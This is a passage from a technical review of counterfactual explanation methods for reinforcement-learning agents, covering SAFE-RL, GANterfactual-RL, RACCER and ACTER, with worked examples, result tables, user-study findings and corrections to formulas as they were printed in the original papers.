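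Changing a pixel by 100 shades adds 5 to this sum if its saliency is 0.95 and 90 if its saliency is 0.1. Unlike the round trip, this term compares s′ directly with s. It closely resembles Wachter's distance, which also sums the weighted absolute change in each feature, but here the weights come from the policy rather than the spread of the data.

SAFE-RL differs from GANterfactual-RL in three other ways:

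- The policy itself replaces D_cls in the loss.
- The generator produces all four greyscale frames, plus a colour version of the latest one for people to look at.
- The generator also predicts the saliency map of its own output, and a further loss compares this prediction with the real map. In an earlier version for classifiers, the generator had simply copied the map it received.

(As printed, the generator's total loss has the wrong sign on the realism term and omits the round-trip term, although the paper gives that term a weight of 10.)

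Samadi and colleagues switched the two saliency losses on and off for a DQN agent on the highway:

| Penalty outside salient regions | Saliency prediction | Validity | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 77% | 78% |
| Off | On | 95% | 77% |
| On | Off | 81% | 55% |
| On | On | 100% | 58% |

The penalty makes the changes sparser, and predicting the saliency map raises validity. The loss in the first row already includes the policy, yet the validity in that row is close to the 74% that GANterfactual-RL achieved for the same agent. Replacing D_cls with the real policy therefore seems to help little on its own. The much larger gain in the X-ray study came from adding a classifier to a loss that had none.

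SAFE-RL's validity was close to 100% on the highway task but much lower on two Atari games. In Space Invaders, it reached 46% to 57%, compared with 30% to 35% for GANterfactual-RL. In Ms. Pac-Man, it reached 39% to 43%, compared with 25% to 41% for GANterfactual-RL. Including the policy in the loss therefore does not ensure that the policy takes the target action.

The saliency map can also point the generator to the wrong place, because it shows what the policy responds to in the original state and does not depend on the target action. If adding a car to an empty lane would make the policy change lanes, that part of the road may still have low saliency, so the penalty discourages adding the car. The penalty does not rule out such changes, since SAFE-RL often adds cars.

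In one example, the agent accelerates on the highway. To make it move left instead, SAFE-RL blocks the lane ahead and the lane to the right. To make it slow down, SAFE-RL surrounds the car in all lanes. Samadi and colleagues consider these changes evidence of a rational policy. But when they asked for a change that would make the agent keep its speed, SAFE-RL blocked the right lane. The agent was already at top speed and rated keeping speed and accelerating as equally good, so almost any small change could have broken the tie. A user might wrongly conclude that the right lane mattered. Samadi and colleagues did not run a user study, but infer from earlier ones that sparser images would be easier to understand.

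For image classifiers, *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) applies a restriction like SAFE-RL's to a diffusion model, so that it edits only regions relevant to the decision. The researchers report that their method runs more than 30 times as fast as their baseline.

### Errors that training does not rule out

Neither generator checks whether its image makes the policy choose the target action. A developer can run the policy on each image and discard those that fail, but generating the image again will not help. As *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) points out, StarGAN learns a deterministic mapping for each domain, so the same state and target action always give the same image. If any other action is acceptable, the developer can try them all. With four alternatives that each succeed half the time, at least one would work in 94% of cases if the failures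 were independent. For a specific action, the developer would have to use a search instead, perhaps starting from the failed image.

Failures are most likely when the target action is rare in situations like the original one. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) describes a similar problem with images of digits. Small changes gave reasonable results, but extreme changes produced nonsense. The discriminator's training data included no such combinations, so it could not distinguish real ones from fakes, and the generator learned to exploit this. A request for an emergency stop on an empty road could fail for the same reason.

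Huber and colleagues define the domains for a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. With a stochastic policy, one state can belong to several domains. The braking policy in the earlier example brakes with probability 0.27 at a gap of 30 metres, 0.5 at 20 metres and 0.73 at 10 metres. If the recorded action determines the domain, D_cls can at best reproduce these probabilities. Its loss for braking is then 1.31, 0.69 and 0.31 at the three gaps. This loss pushes the generator to shorten the gap to well below 20 metres, the distance below which braking is the more likely action. Labelling each state with its most probable action would restore a sharp boundary.

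A half-trained policy is harder to handle because its actions may follow no clear pattern. In the taxi example from *STACHE*, every state next to the factual one led to a different action. A discriminator trained on such a policy would probably learn a smoother rule, and the generated images would make the policy look more consistent than it is. This would mislead a developer looking for faults. No one appears to have tested either generator on half-trained policies.

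Image generators can duplicate, misplace or erase objects. In driving tests by Samadi and colleagues, GANterfactual-RL moved some cars off the road and faded out others that were irrelevant to the decision. The losses compare pixels, not objects, so a missing ball barely affects the reconstruction error even if the game depends on it. SAFE-RL's penalty protects objects only outside the salient regions, but SAFE-RL makes most of its changes inside them.

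**Reachability.** Both generators learn from separate states, not from the transitions between them. SAFE-RL's four frames capture only a moment of motion, and GANterfactual-RL captures none. The discriminator can therefore reject a frame that looks unlike the game, but not a realistic frame that the agent cannot reach. When SAFE-RL adds vehicles around a car to make it slow down, the image doesn't show whether any sequence of actions could lead to that state.

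## Searching through the actions that lead to a counterfactual state

In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic avoid unreachable states by trying out sequences of the agent's actions in a simulator. The counterfactual state is the one at the end of a chosen sequence, so the user also learns how to reach it. Like Wachter's method, theirs minimises a weighted sum, but the terms describe the sequence of actions, and none measures how much the features change.

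The method needs a simulator that can start from the factual state. It also needs the action the policy picks in any state and the policy's action probabilities or Q-values, but it doesn't need gradients or access to the policy's weights.

### Three properties of a sequence of actions

Suppose a sequence A of n actions leads from the factual state s₀ through s₁, s₂ and so on to the counterfactual state s′. Gajcin and Dusparic score it on three properties:

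- reachability: R = n/k, where k is the largest number of actions the search allows
- fidelity: F = 1 − P(a₁ | s₀) × P(a₂ | s₁) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ₋₁), where P(a | s) is the policy's probability of picking action a in state s
- stochastic certainty: S = 1 − P(π(s′) = a′), the probability that the policy does not pick the target action a′ after the sequence

Despite the names, lower is better for all three. The loss is

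L(A) = αR + βF + γS

R replaces Wachter's distance, and S replaces the output term. S is included because the environment can change while the agent is on its way. For example, a path that was clear when the user asked may be blocked by the time the agent gets there.

F has no counterpart in Wachter's loss. It penalises states that the agent's policy would rarely reach, such as one where an agent that prefers blue keys holds a red key.

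The agents in Gajcin and Dusparic's tests always take the action with the highest Q-value, so the true value of each P is 1 or 0. Instead, they calculate P by applying softmax to the Q-values. So for these agents, F measures how good the actions are by the agent's own estimate, on a scale that depends on the size of the rewards.

F also penalises length, which R already does. If the policy gives each of five actions a probability of 0.7, their product is only 0.17. In a later definition, Gajcin replaces the product with an average, which stays at 0.7 however long the sequence is. (As printed, the new formula divides by the number of simulated runs but not by the number of steps, so it can exceed 1.)

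The October 2023 version of *RACCER* contains an error in the third property. It defines S as one minus a probability, but then estimates S as the share of simulated runs in which the policy picks the target action. As printed, the formula would make minimising the loss favour sequences after which the policy rarely picks that action. The 2024 conference version subtracts the share from one. Both versions report the same results, so the mistake was probably only in the printed formula.

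### The tree search on a small grid

The number of possible action sequences grows too fast to try them all, so Gajcin and Dusparic use a heuristic tree search. Each node is a state and each branch is an action.

In the earlier grid, the wall between columns 3 and 4 is open only in row 5. The agent is at row 3, column 3, and moves down. A user asks what would make it move right. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in place. In this example, the policy gives its preferred move a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each, k is 20, and all three weights are 1.

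The tree starts with the factual state alone. The search expands it by trying all four moves from that state and adding the resulting states. Because moves can fail, the search samples the result of each one, so the same move can lead to several nodes.

The search estimates S by replaying each action sequence 10 times from the factual state and counting how often the policy then picks the target action. None of the four single moves brings the agent to a state where it would move right, so S is 1 for each. The loss is 0.05 + 0.3 + 1 = 1.35 for down and 0.05 + 0.9 + 1 = 1.95 for each of the other three.

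**Selection.** The search next walks down the tree to choose a state to expand. At each node n, it takes the action with the highest value of

Q(n, a) + C√(ln N(n) / N(n, a))

where Q(n, a) is the average score of the states that action a has led to, N counts visits and C is a constant. This is the UCT rule, which programs that play board games also use. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours actions that the search has rarely tried. If the score is minus the loss, down wins with −1.35, since the search has tried every move once.

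The search now expands row 4, column 3. Another move down takes the agent to row 5, where the policy moves right. The probability that both moves succeed is 0.64, so S is 0.36 and the loss is 0.1 + 0.51 + 0.36 = 0.97. The other three moves from row 4 don't lead to a useful state, and each has a loss of 2.03.

**Back-propagation.** The search passes these results up the tree. If the value of a move is the average over all states below it, the loss for the first move down rises from 1.35 to 1.68, because the average includes three poor results and only one good one. With C at 1, the UCT rule now gives −0.78 for down and −0.68 for each other move, so the search tries one of the other moves next.

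After 300 rounds, the search discards every state in which the policy does not pick the target action, and returns the remaining state with the lowest loss. This filter is necessary because the loss depends mostly on the action sequence, and the same sequence can lead to different states. For example, if one of two moves down fails, the agent ends in row 4, where the policy still moves down instead of picking the target action, but the loss is still 0.97.

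| Sequence | End state | R | F | S | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down twice | Row 5, column 3 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| Down three times, with one failed move | Row 5, column 3 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Down, down, right, up, up | Row 3, column 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.73 |

The last row leads to the cell just across the wall. A search by feature distance would have returned this cell, but here it has by far the highest loss. The second row has the lowest loss because a spare move raises the probability of success from 64% to about 90%. However, an estimate of a 64% probability from 10 simulations is typically off by 15 percentage points, so random error can change which of the first two rows has the lower loss.

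### Weights of −1

The example treats the score as minus the loss because the formulas printed in *RACCER* contradict each other. They use the same quantity in the UCT rule, which picks the action with the highest average, and in the last step, which picks the state with the lowest loss. One of the two steps therefore optimizes in the wrong direction, whichever sign the weights have.

Gajcin and Dusparic list all three weights as −1. This suits the UCT rule, but the last step would then return the longest, least likely and least certain sequence. The results table in an earlier version of *RACCER* lists each property already multiplied by its weight, on a scale from −1 to 0, and treats values near 0 as best, so the program probably maximises throughout. The short sequences in the results also suggest that the search worked as intended. Gajcin later lists the weights as 1 but leaves the UCT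 rule unchanged.

### Tests against GANterfactual-RL

Gajcin and Dusparic tested the method on two games, each played on a 5-by-5 grid. In Stochastic GridWorld, the agent has to shoot a dragon from the same row or column, with nothing in between. Trees and walls in the middle column can block its way. The agent can chop them down, but they may reappear. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to reach a goal, and moves that start on ice sometimes fail. They used DQN agents and compared the method with GANterfactual-RL.

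| | GridWorld, GANterfactual-RL | GridWorld, RACCER | Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake, RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a counterfactual | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| Validity | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| States possible under the rules | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of features changed | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| R | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| F | 1.0 | 0.79 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
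| S | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

RACCER's validity score is perfect because its filter discards every invalid counterfactual. The share of questions that get a valid answer is a more informative measure, and RACCER's lead is smaller on it. In GridWorld, RACCER gave a valid answer to about 75% of questions and GANterfactual-RL to 58%, though some of GANterfactual-RL's valid answers may show impossible states. In Frozen Lake, the figures were 81% and 46%.

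### Questions without an answer

RACCER found no counterfactual for 123 of the 500 questions in GridWorld. Gajcin and Dusparic found that in 80 of these cases, a well-trained agent would never take the target action. For example, if the dragon is in the rightmost column, the agent never needs to move left. GANterfactual-RL could find a valid state for this question by moving the dragon, which the agent's actions cannot do.

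The search missed an existing answer for the other 43 questions, or 8.6% of the total. In Frozen Lake, it found nothing for 77 of 400 questions, but 72 of these had no answer, so it missed only 5. *RACCER* gives this as 0.0125% of cases, but 5 out of 400 is 1.25%.

Finding no counterfactual can be useful, since "the agent would never move left from here" is a reasonable explanation. But the user cannot tell from a failed search whether there was none to find or the search ran out of rounds. Gajcin and Dusparic could distinguish these cases only by examining the failures afterwards.

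### How fair the comparison was

RACCER changed fewer features than the baseline, GANterfactual-RL, even though RACCER's loss does not penalize feature changes. This surprised Gajcin and Dusparic, who suspect that the baseline did worse because Huber and colleagues built it for images. Both games instead describe the state with a short list of discrete features.

The baseline's scores for R, F and S mostly measure how rarely the agent could reach the baseline's counterfactual states, because Gajcin and Dusparic gave any state they did not find within 20 actions the worst score, 1, on all three. If the states they did find took about as many actions as RACCER's, the baseline's average R of 0.98 means that they found only about 2% of its states.

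Requiring an exact match is also strict in GridWorld. Even with the dragon in a fixed position, the agent can be on any of about 25 squares, and each of the five squares in the middle column can be empty or hold a tree or a wall, which gives about 6,000 combinations. A counterfactual state with one tree out of place counts as unreachable, even if the agent can easily reach a state that differs only in that tree. The low score in Frozen Lake is more justified, because the baseline changed 61% of the features there, while the agent's moves change only its own position.

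Gajcin later repeated the tests with weights of 1 and a limit of 5 actions, counting only valid counterfactuals as answers. RACCER's tree search answered 85% of questions in GridWorld and 80% in Frozen Lake, against 18% and 69% for GANterfactual-RL. A genetic algorithm searched for action sequences leading to GANterfactual-RL's states and found one in fewer than 5% of cases, which supports the original finding on reachability. But GANterfactual-RL's success rate in GridWorld fell from 58% in the first test to 18% in the second, so its results seem to depend heavily on how it was set up and trained.

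In the new tests, RACCER's counterfactuals were just under two actions away on average, but the sequences led to the target action only 58% of the time in GridWorld and 50% in Frozen Lake, compared with 82% and 92% earlier. The reduced maximum number of actions may be part of the reason. R divides the number of actions by this maximum, so each extra action now adds 0.2 to the loss instead of 0.05. In the grid example, this raises the loss to 1.27 for two moves down and 1.36 for three, so the search would no longer include the spare move.

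### An agent with little training

Developers often need explanations most when a policy is not yet good, so Gajcin and Dusparic also trained agents for a tenth of the usual time. They expected GANterfactual-RL to struggle because these agents act partly at random.

The first results seemed to confirm this. In GridWorld, the share of the baseline's states that were possible fell from 76% to 47%, and in Frozen Lake the baseline's validity fell from 0.46 to 0.20. Gajcin and Dusparic report that RACCER did about as well as before, which is true of the quality of its counterfactuals. But in Frozen Lake it found a counterfactual for only 43.5% of questions, down from 80.75%. This may be because an agent with little training never takes some actions in the states nearby.

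Gajcin repeated the test and did not fully reproduce either result. In GridWorld, the baseline answered more questions for the agent with little training than for the fully trained one (22% compared with 18%), and more of its states were possible (54% compared with 32%). In Frozen Lake, its share of answered questions did fall with less training, from 69% to 20%, while RACCER's rose from 80% to 88%. Gajcin concludes that a poorly trained policy does not necessarily make GANterfactual-RL worse.

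### The same search with a supervised loss

The comparison with GANterfactual-RL changes both the loss and the search method, so we cannot tell from it which one matters. The earlier version of *RACCER* came closer to separating them with two baselines, one using a genetic algorithm and the other using RACCER's own tree search. Both minimised a loss built from ordinary supervised properties: distance in a latent space, the number of changed features, and an autoencoder's reconstruction error as a measure of plausibility. In that version, RACCER's third property was the total reward along the sequence of actions instead of fidelity.

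In GridWorld, the tree search found a counterfactual for 73% of questions with RACCER's loss and 57% with the supervised loss. Gajcin and Dusparic explain that the supervised loss favours states that resemble the factual state, so the search kept following branches where the agent shoots and misses, because a missed shot changes nothing. Feature distance can therefore be a poor guide even when the goal is only to find a valid state.

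Otherwise, each loss mostly did well on the measures it was designed to optimize. RACCER's counterfactuals were about two actions away, compared with about three for the baselines, and were more likely to lead to the target action. But they changed 3.2 features on average, compared with 2.1 for the tree search with the supervised loss.

The other task was chess, with the program Stockfish as the policy. Gajcin and Dusparic put together 63 positions in which a player might attack too early, and asked what would make the final move of the attack the right one. The genetic algorithm often added, removed or replaced pieces against the rules, so none of its positions could be reached. But the task allowed only one move, so it was a very limited test of searching through sequences of actions.

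### What people learned from the counterfactuals

Gajcin and Dusparic ran a user study with each set of baselines. In the first study, 46 participants saw situations from GridWorld and chose the sequence of actions they expected from the agent. They then saw a counterfactual state in which the agent would shoot, and answered again. Those who saw RACCER's counterfactuals chose the right sequence 57% of the time, compared with 23% for those who saw the genetic algorithm's.

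The question participants were asked may partly explain this large difference. RACCER searches for a state that the agent is likely to pass through before it shoots, so its counterfactual reveals part of the sequence that participants had to predict. The two groups rated the explanations about equally.

In the second study, which compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, participants predicted single actions instead. Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 153 people and kept the 121 who passed the attention checks, 63 in the RACCER group and 58 in the GANterfactual-RL group. Each participant studied two agents, one that went around walls to keep costs down and one that chopped through them to save time. For each agent, participants saw 10 situations with the agent's action and two counterfactual states, one in which it would chop and one in which it would shoot. They then predicted its action in 10 new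 situations without explanations.

| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions predicted correctly | 70.94% | 76.19% | 0.0185 |
| Right agent chosen for a given preference | 58.62% | 53.17% | 0.6509 |

The gain in prediction is small, about one more correct answer out of 20. The study had no group without counterfactuals, so it cannot show how much either method helped. It may also understate RACCER's advantage in practice, because Gajcin and Dusparic showed participants only states that were possible under the rules, which excluded the impossible states that GANterfactual-RL often produces.

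For the second row, participants chose which agent they would use to keep costs low and which to finish quickly. Neither group did much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Huber and colleagues had found the same in their Pacman study. Gajcin suggests that a counterfactual explains a single decision and so reveals little about an agent's general preferences.

Participants rated RACCER's explanations as more useful for understanding the agent (p = 0.0057), more complete (p = 0.0095) and more detailed (p = 0.019). Only the difference in usefulness would remain significant after a standard correction for comparing all seven qualities they rated.

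### The cost of simulation

GridWorld has six possible actions, so 300 rounds of expansion add at least 1,800 states to the tree. At 10 simulations per state, one explanation takes at least 18,000 simulated runs. Gajcin reports an average of 44 seconds per explanation in GridWorld and 27 seconds in Frozen Lake.

The search time depends mainly on the simulator. Simulating one action takes about 0.06 seconds in a highway driving task, over 700 times as long as in GridWorld. The tree search could take as long as an hour to produce a single explanation in that task or in a tomato-growing task, so Gajcin left it out of those tests and used faster evolutionary variants of RACCER.

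In the bike-sharing task, the tree search found a counterfactual for 99% of the states that Gajcin and colleagues tested, but any change of action counted as a counterfactual. The search is much harder when a user asks about one particular action out of 250, because few nearby states are likely to lead to exactly that action.

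## Producing several different counterfactuals

RACCER's tree search returns the single state with the lowest loss, and GANterfactual-RL returns one state for each target action. Mothilal and colleagues built DiCE to return a set of counterfactuals, and used the determinant of a similarity matrix to make them differ from one another.

Researchers still use the determinant for classifiers. *GradCFA* (2026) includes it in a gradient search on neural networks, and *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* subtracts it from 1 to get a penalty. But no one appears to have used it on a trained policy. Remman and Lekkas tried DiCE on a robot, but they ran its genetic algorithm, not the gradient search for which Mothilal and colleagues designed the determinant. To produce several counterfactuals for a policy, researchers have instead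 used multi-objective evolutionary algorithms.

### What can differ between two answers

*Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy et al., 2023) compares 33 methods that give several counterfactuals for one prediction, and finds three meanings of "diverse". The counterfactuals can differ in their feature values, as in DiCE, in the actions they require from the user, or in their trade-offs, so that one changes fewer features and another stays closer to the original.

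Laugel and colleagues classify 24 of the 33 methods as aiming for different feature values. They doubt that users need this, except as a rough substitute for different actions. They make an exception for debugging, where a developer can learn more about the boundary between classes from widely spread counterfactuals.

For a loan applicant, changing different features usually means taking different actions, such as raising an income or paying off a debt. For a policy, the same action can lead to different counterfactual states. The braking agent from the earlier example keeps its speed at a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, but would brake at a gap of 15 metres or 5 metres. These two states are one scaled unit apart, which gives a determinant of 0.75 out of a possible 1, but the agent reaches both by keeping its speed, for three seconds or for five. Different actions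 can also lead to the same state. An agent in a grid, for example, may be able to reach the same cell by crossing ice or by going around it. A user may care a great deal about which route it takes, but the determinant is 0 because the two counterfactual states are identical.

Counterfactuals about a policy can also differ in when the agent would have had to act. A driver might have avoided a crash by braking hard one second earlier or by slowing down gently five seconds earlier.

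### What the determinant needs from a distance

Each entry of DiCE's matrix is 1/(1 + distance), so any fault in the distance measure also affects the diversity score. Gajcin found such a fault when testing S-GEN, a supervised-learning method that rewards differences between features directly, without a determinant. S-GEN produces semifactuals, which here are states in which the agent still avoids a given action. On a simulated tomato farm, its sets of three scored 178 for feature diversity, while two methods that search through the agent's actions scored 4.5 and 2.0. S-GEN had often just changed the day of the year, which runs from 1 to 365. Only 40% of the states in these sets were possible under the farm's rules, compared with 83% when S-GEN returned one state at a time.

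Without scaling, two states that differ only by 100 days would have a determinant of 0.9999, almost the maximum of 1. Dividing each feature by its spread would reduce the effect of the date but would not make the states possible.

Counting the steps between states would solve some of these problems and create another, because the count can depend on direction. If one state is a steps from the other, and the way back takes b steps, then

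det(K) = 1 − 1/((1 + a)(1 + b))

If there is no way back, b is infinite and the determinant is 1, whatever a is. Two chess positions one pawn move apart would therefore count as completely different. Unlike a step count, a learned temporal distance has the gradient that DiCE's search needs, but the search would have to estimate the distance in both directions for every pair of candidates. Ten candidates would require 90 estimates at every step of the search.

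### Keeping every answer that no other beats

NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm from 2002, doesn't need a measure of distance between states. It compares solutions on several objectives without adding the objectives together. One solution *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The algorithm searches for the *Pareto front*, the set of solutions that no other solution dominates.

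The algorithm starts with a population of N candidates and creates new ones by combining and randomly altering them. It then sorts old and new candidates together into layers. The top layer contains the candidates that no other candidate dominates, the next contains those dominated only by candidates in the top layer, and so on. The algorithm fills the next generation from the top layer down until it has N members. If the last layer does not fit entirely, the algorithm picks the candidates with the fewest close neighbours, using a measure called *crowding distance*.

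In the earlier grid with the wall, moving down three times is longer and less likely under the policy than moving down twice, but more certain to lead to the target action. Neither sequence dominates the other, so both are kept. The five-move route around the wall is discarded because it is worse than both on all three objectives. Optimizing a weighted sum would have returned only one of the first two, depending on the weights.

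However, both remaining sequences end in the same cell, at row 5, column 3, so DiCE's determinant for this pair would be 0. NSGA-II drops the only sequence that ends in a different cell. Standard crowding distance does not prevent this because it measures the distance between candidates' scores, not between their states. A Pareto front therefore offers different trade-offs, and it includes different states or actions only if their scores happen to differ.

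### ACTER: other actions before a failure

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) uses NSGA-II to explain failures. A user defines what counts as a failure, such as a collision, and the algorithm searches for changes to the agent's last k actions that would have avoided it. In the paper's example, a car would have avoided a crash if it had been in either neighbouring lane, but another vehicle was blocking the left lane, so the car could only have moved right. A counterfactual state alone would not show this. Of the six works Saulières lists that compare an agent's run with an altered one, only *ACTER* uses an evolutionary algorithm.

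| Property | What it measures | Role in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whether the new actions avoid the failure if all random events stay the same | Constraint |
| Proximity | Average change per action | Minimise |
| Sparsity | Number of changed actions | Minimise |
| Stochastic uncertainty | Probability of avoiding the failure when random events vary | Maximise, despite the name |
| Recency | How far back the changes are | Minimise |

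If the actions are discrete, proximity is sparsity divided by k, so there are only three distinct objectives. The printed formula for recency gives every changed action the same weight, 2/(k(k + 1)), however long ago it was. When k is 5, any single change would score 0.07. But methods that change only one action score between 0.09 and 0.31 in the results, so the program presumably also multiplies this weight by the action's age.

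The tests used a highway agent, which crashed in 247 of 1,000 episodes, and a tomato-growing agent, which lost its plant in 62 of 2,000. The search could change the last 5 actions on the highway and the last 10 on the farm. Each of the five baselines picks one past action, such as one the agent was unsure about, and tries random replacements for it.

| | Highway, ACTER | Highway, baselines | Farm, ACTER | Farm, baselines |
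|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures with an answer | 89% | 15–53% | 100% | 0–92% |
| Success when random events vary | 0.85 | 0.61–0.76 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Share of actions changed | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Sequences per failure | 2.36 | 1.23–1.72 | 2.04 | At most 1 |
| Difference between sequences | 0.37 | 0.09–0.15 | 0.09 | 0.0 |

ACTER found more counterfactual sequences, and they were more varied, although diversity is not among its objectives. Part of its lead in the last row comes from having more sequences, because the printed formula adds up the differences between all pairs of sequences. In the farm environment, the plant often died because the agent harvested too late. Harvesting sooner was usually enough to save it, which left little room for variety.

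Gajcin and Dusparic write that ACTER had the best stochastic uncertainty in both environments, but their table gives 0.0 for every method that found a counterfactual in the farm environment. ACTER's sequences would have saved the plant in the weather that occurred but almost never in other weather, so they explain the past failure but would be poor advice for the next season.

In a user study, 60 people looked at explanations of ten highway crashes. Half saw ACTER's alternative actions, and the others saw only which action to change. Both groups then explained nine new crashes on their own. The ACTER group identified the action responsible in 42.6% of cases and found a way to prevent the crash in 17.0%. The other group did so in 42.2% and 18.5%, so the alternative actions made no measurable difference.

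Participants in the ACTER group rated their explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable, and felt more confident that they understood the agent. None of these differences would remain significant after a standard correction for comparing eight ratings. Gajcin and Dusparic still find the added confidence worrying, because the group did not perform better.

The study did not test whether having several counterfactuals is useful. Gajcin and Dusparic chose test crashes that only one alternative sequence would have prevented, so knowing several ways to avoid a crash could not improve a participant's score.

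### RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind

Gajcin also used NSGA-II to search for counterfactual states, in two variants of RACCER. These variants treat the length of the action sequence, its likelihood under the policy and the certainty of the target action as separate objectives, whereas the tree search adds them up. The algorithm collects every state in which the policy picks the target action, gives it the scores of the sequence that led there, and returns the states that no other state dominates. In the main tests, it ran for 25 generations and simulated 24 sequences ten times each per generation. The total of about 6,000 simulated runs is a third of the tree search's minimum in GridWorld.

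RACCER-Advance searches ahead from the current state. RACCER-Rewind starts five steps back, and both actions and random events may differ from the recorded run. It counts distance from the first action that differs, so if only the fourth of five actions changes, the distance is 2.

| Environment | Counterfactuals per state, Advance | Counterfactuals per state, Rewind | Feature diversity, Advance | Feature diversity, Rewind |
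|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 9.89 | 8.28 | 2.39 | 3.28 |
| GridWorld | 3.24 | 3.07 | 1.47 | 5.28 |
| Highway | 2.55 | 2.33 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Farm | 1.75 | 1.66 | 2.67 | 2.95 |

GANterfactual-RL and the tree search each return one counterfactual, so Gajcin gives them a diversity of 0. Both variants were also several times faster than the tree search, taking about 3 seconds per state in Frozen Lake and 6 to 7 in GridWorld. They still took around eight minutes in the highway environment.

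The number of counterfactuals is a poor measure of their variety. In Frozen Lake, the agent's moves change only its own position, so ten counterfactuals differ only in which of the grid's 25 cells the agent occupies. The diversity formula also favours large sets, because it adds up the distances between all pairs and divides by the number of states. Ten states that are all 1 apart score 4.5, while two such states score 0.5.

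The comparison is fairer in GridWorld because both variants return about three states. Rewind's states are much further apart. But Gajcin reports exactly the same two diversity scores for a GridWorld policy with a tenth of the training, even though the number of counterfactuals changed. At least one pair of scores is probably a copying error.

### The bike-sharing test

Gajcin and colleagues included both variants in their EARL library, along with the tree search and a version of GANterfactual-RL that works on features instead of images. They compared the four methods on the bike-sharing policy, whose state has 38 features. From 306 recorded states, they picked 100 in which the best and worst actions differed most.

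| | GANterfactual-RL | Tree search | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | About 5 · 10⁴ s | None | None | None |
| Time per counterfactual | Under 1 ms | 191 s | 35 s | 71 s |
| States with an answer | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Share of features changed | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Plausible | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Counterfactuals per state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

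The last row is surprising because Gajcin and colleagues present NSGA-II as a way to produce diverse counterfactuals. In an earlier test on the same task, Gajcin had asked for one particular action per state and also got a single counterfactual each time. Gajcin suspected that too few states led to any one of the 250 possible actions, but that cannot explain the later result, because the later test accepted any other action.

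A more likely explanation for the later result is that the question was too easy. The policy may often pick a slightly different action one step later. A single step that follows the policy's own preference is then the shortest and most likely sequence, and probably also among the most certain, so it dominates the others and the Pareto front shrinks to one state. If this is right, the algorithm returns the fewest counterfactuals when the most are available. Gajcin and colleagues could check this by counting how many of the counterfactuals are one step away.

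They also report that Rewind had higher feature diversity than the other methods, whose scores were close to zero, and conclude that it explores a wider range of alternatives. But they define diversity as the distance between pairs of counterfactuals for the same state, and a state with only one counterfactual has no pairs. Perhaps a few states had two counterfactuals and the average of 1.0 is rounded, or the score compares counterfactuals for different states. Either way, the score is weak evidence that a user would have several counterfactuals to choose from.

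The test involved no users. Gajcin and colleagues name this as a limitation and leave user studies to later work.

### What several answers offer a user

The main argument for producing several counterfactuals is that the user's preferences are unknown. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that after a crash, a driver in a hurry would rather hear about changing lanes than about slowing down. A single counterfactual can also give the impression that nothing else mattered. Laugel and colleagues cite research in which medical students who learned a complex concept from one analogy were at high risk of misunderstanding it. They also cite an experiment in which people who saw several counterfactuals understood a classifier better and were more satisfied.

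Nobody appears to have run such an experiment with a policy. In the RACCER study, participants saw two counterfactual states for each situation, but each was for a different target action. In a later study of semifactuals with 90 people, Gajcin's methods could produce several explanations per state, but each participant saw only one, picked at random, to keep the task manageable. That choice suggests that larger sets take more effort to use, since a person has to read and compare every answer.

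Laugel and colleagues add that users must be able to see how the counterfactuals differ. With those on a Pareto front, they often can't. In the grid example, the two end states look identical, so users can see that one counterfactual has a 64% chance of success and the other 90% only if the explanation includes the actions and their scores.

A developer could instead decide in advance which differences matter. Several methods reviewed by Laugel and colleagues divide the feature space into regions and find a counterfactual in each. For a policy, the developer could divide the search by type of action or by moment. One search might allow only changes of speed and another only changes of lane, or each might alter a different one of the last five actions. The user would then get the best counterfactual of each kind, and no one would have to define a distance between states. However, this would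 take longer because every search needs its own simulations. At RACCER-Advance's speed in the bike-sharing task, five searches would take about three minutes.

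## Changing the actions or the policy instead of the state

Wachter's loss has one term for reaching a target and one for staying close to the original, and neither has to refer to the model's input. Researchers have kept both terms while changing the actions in a recorded run or the policy. ACTER, the evolutionary method for explaining failures, changes actions. Other methods change them using exact search or further reinforcement learning, and one method changes the policy's weights by gradient steps.

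### At most k different actions

Tsirtsis and colleagues change at most k actions in a recorded run to maximise its return, whereas Wachter aims for a fixed output. The number of changed actions serves as the distance, but it is capped at k instead of being a penalty that the search can trade against the return.

The altered run must have the same luck as the recorded one, or a better result might only mean better luck. Suppose a car follows another for three seconds, and the gap between them is either long or short. In each second the agent keeps its speed or brakes, and the car ahead drives on or brakes:

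- If only the car ahead brakes, a long gap becomes short and a short gap ends in a collision.
- If only the agent brakes, a short gap becomes long.
- If both brake, a long gap stays long, but a short gap ends in a collision because the agent brakes too late.
- If neither brakes, the gap stays the same.

The agent earns 1 for each second at full speed, 0 for each second of braking and −100 for a collision, without discounting. In the recorded run, it started with a long gap and kept its speed throughout. The gap was still long after the first second but short after the second, and the agent collided with the car ahead in the third, for a return of 1 + 1 − 100 = −98. The car ahead must therefore have driven on in the first second and braked in the other two. The causal model holds this chance behaviour fixed, assuming that the car ahead would have done the same whatever the agent did.

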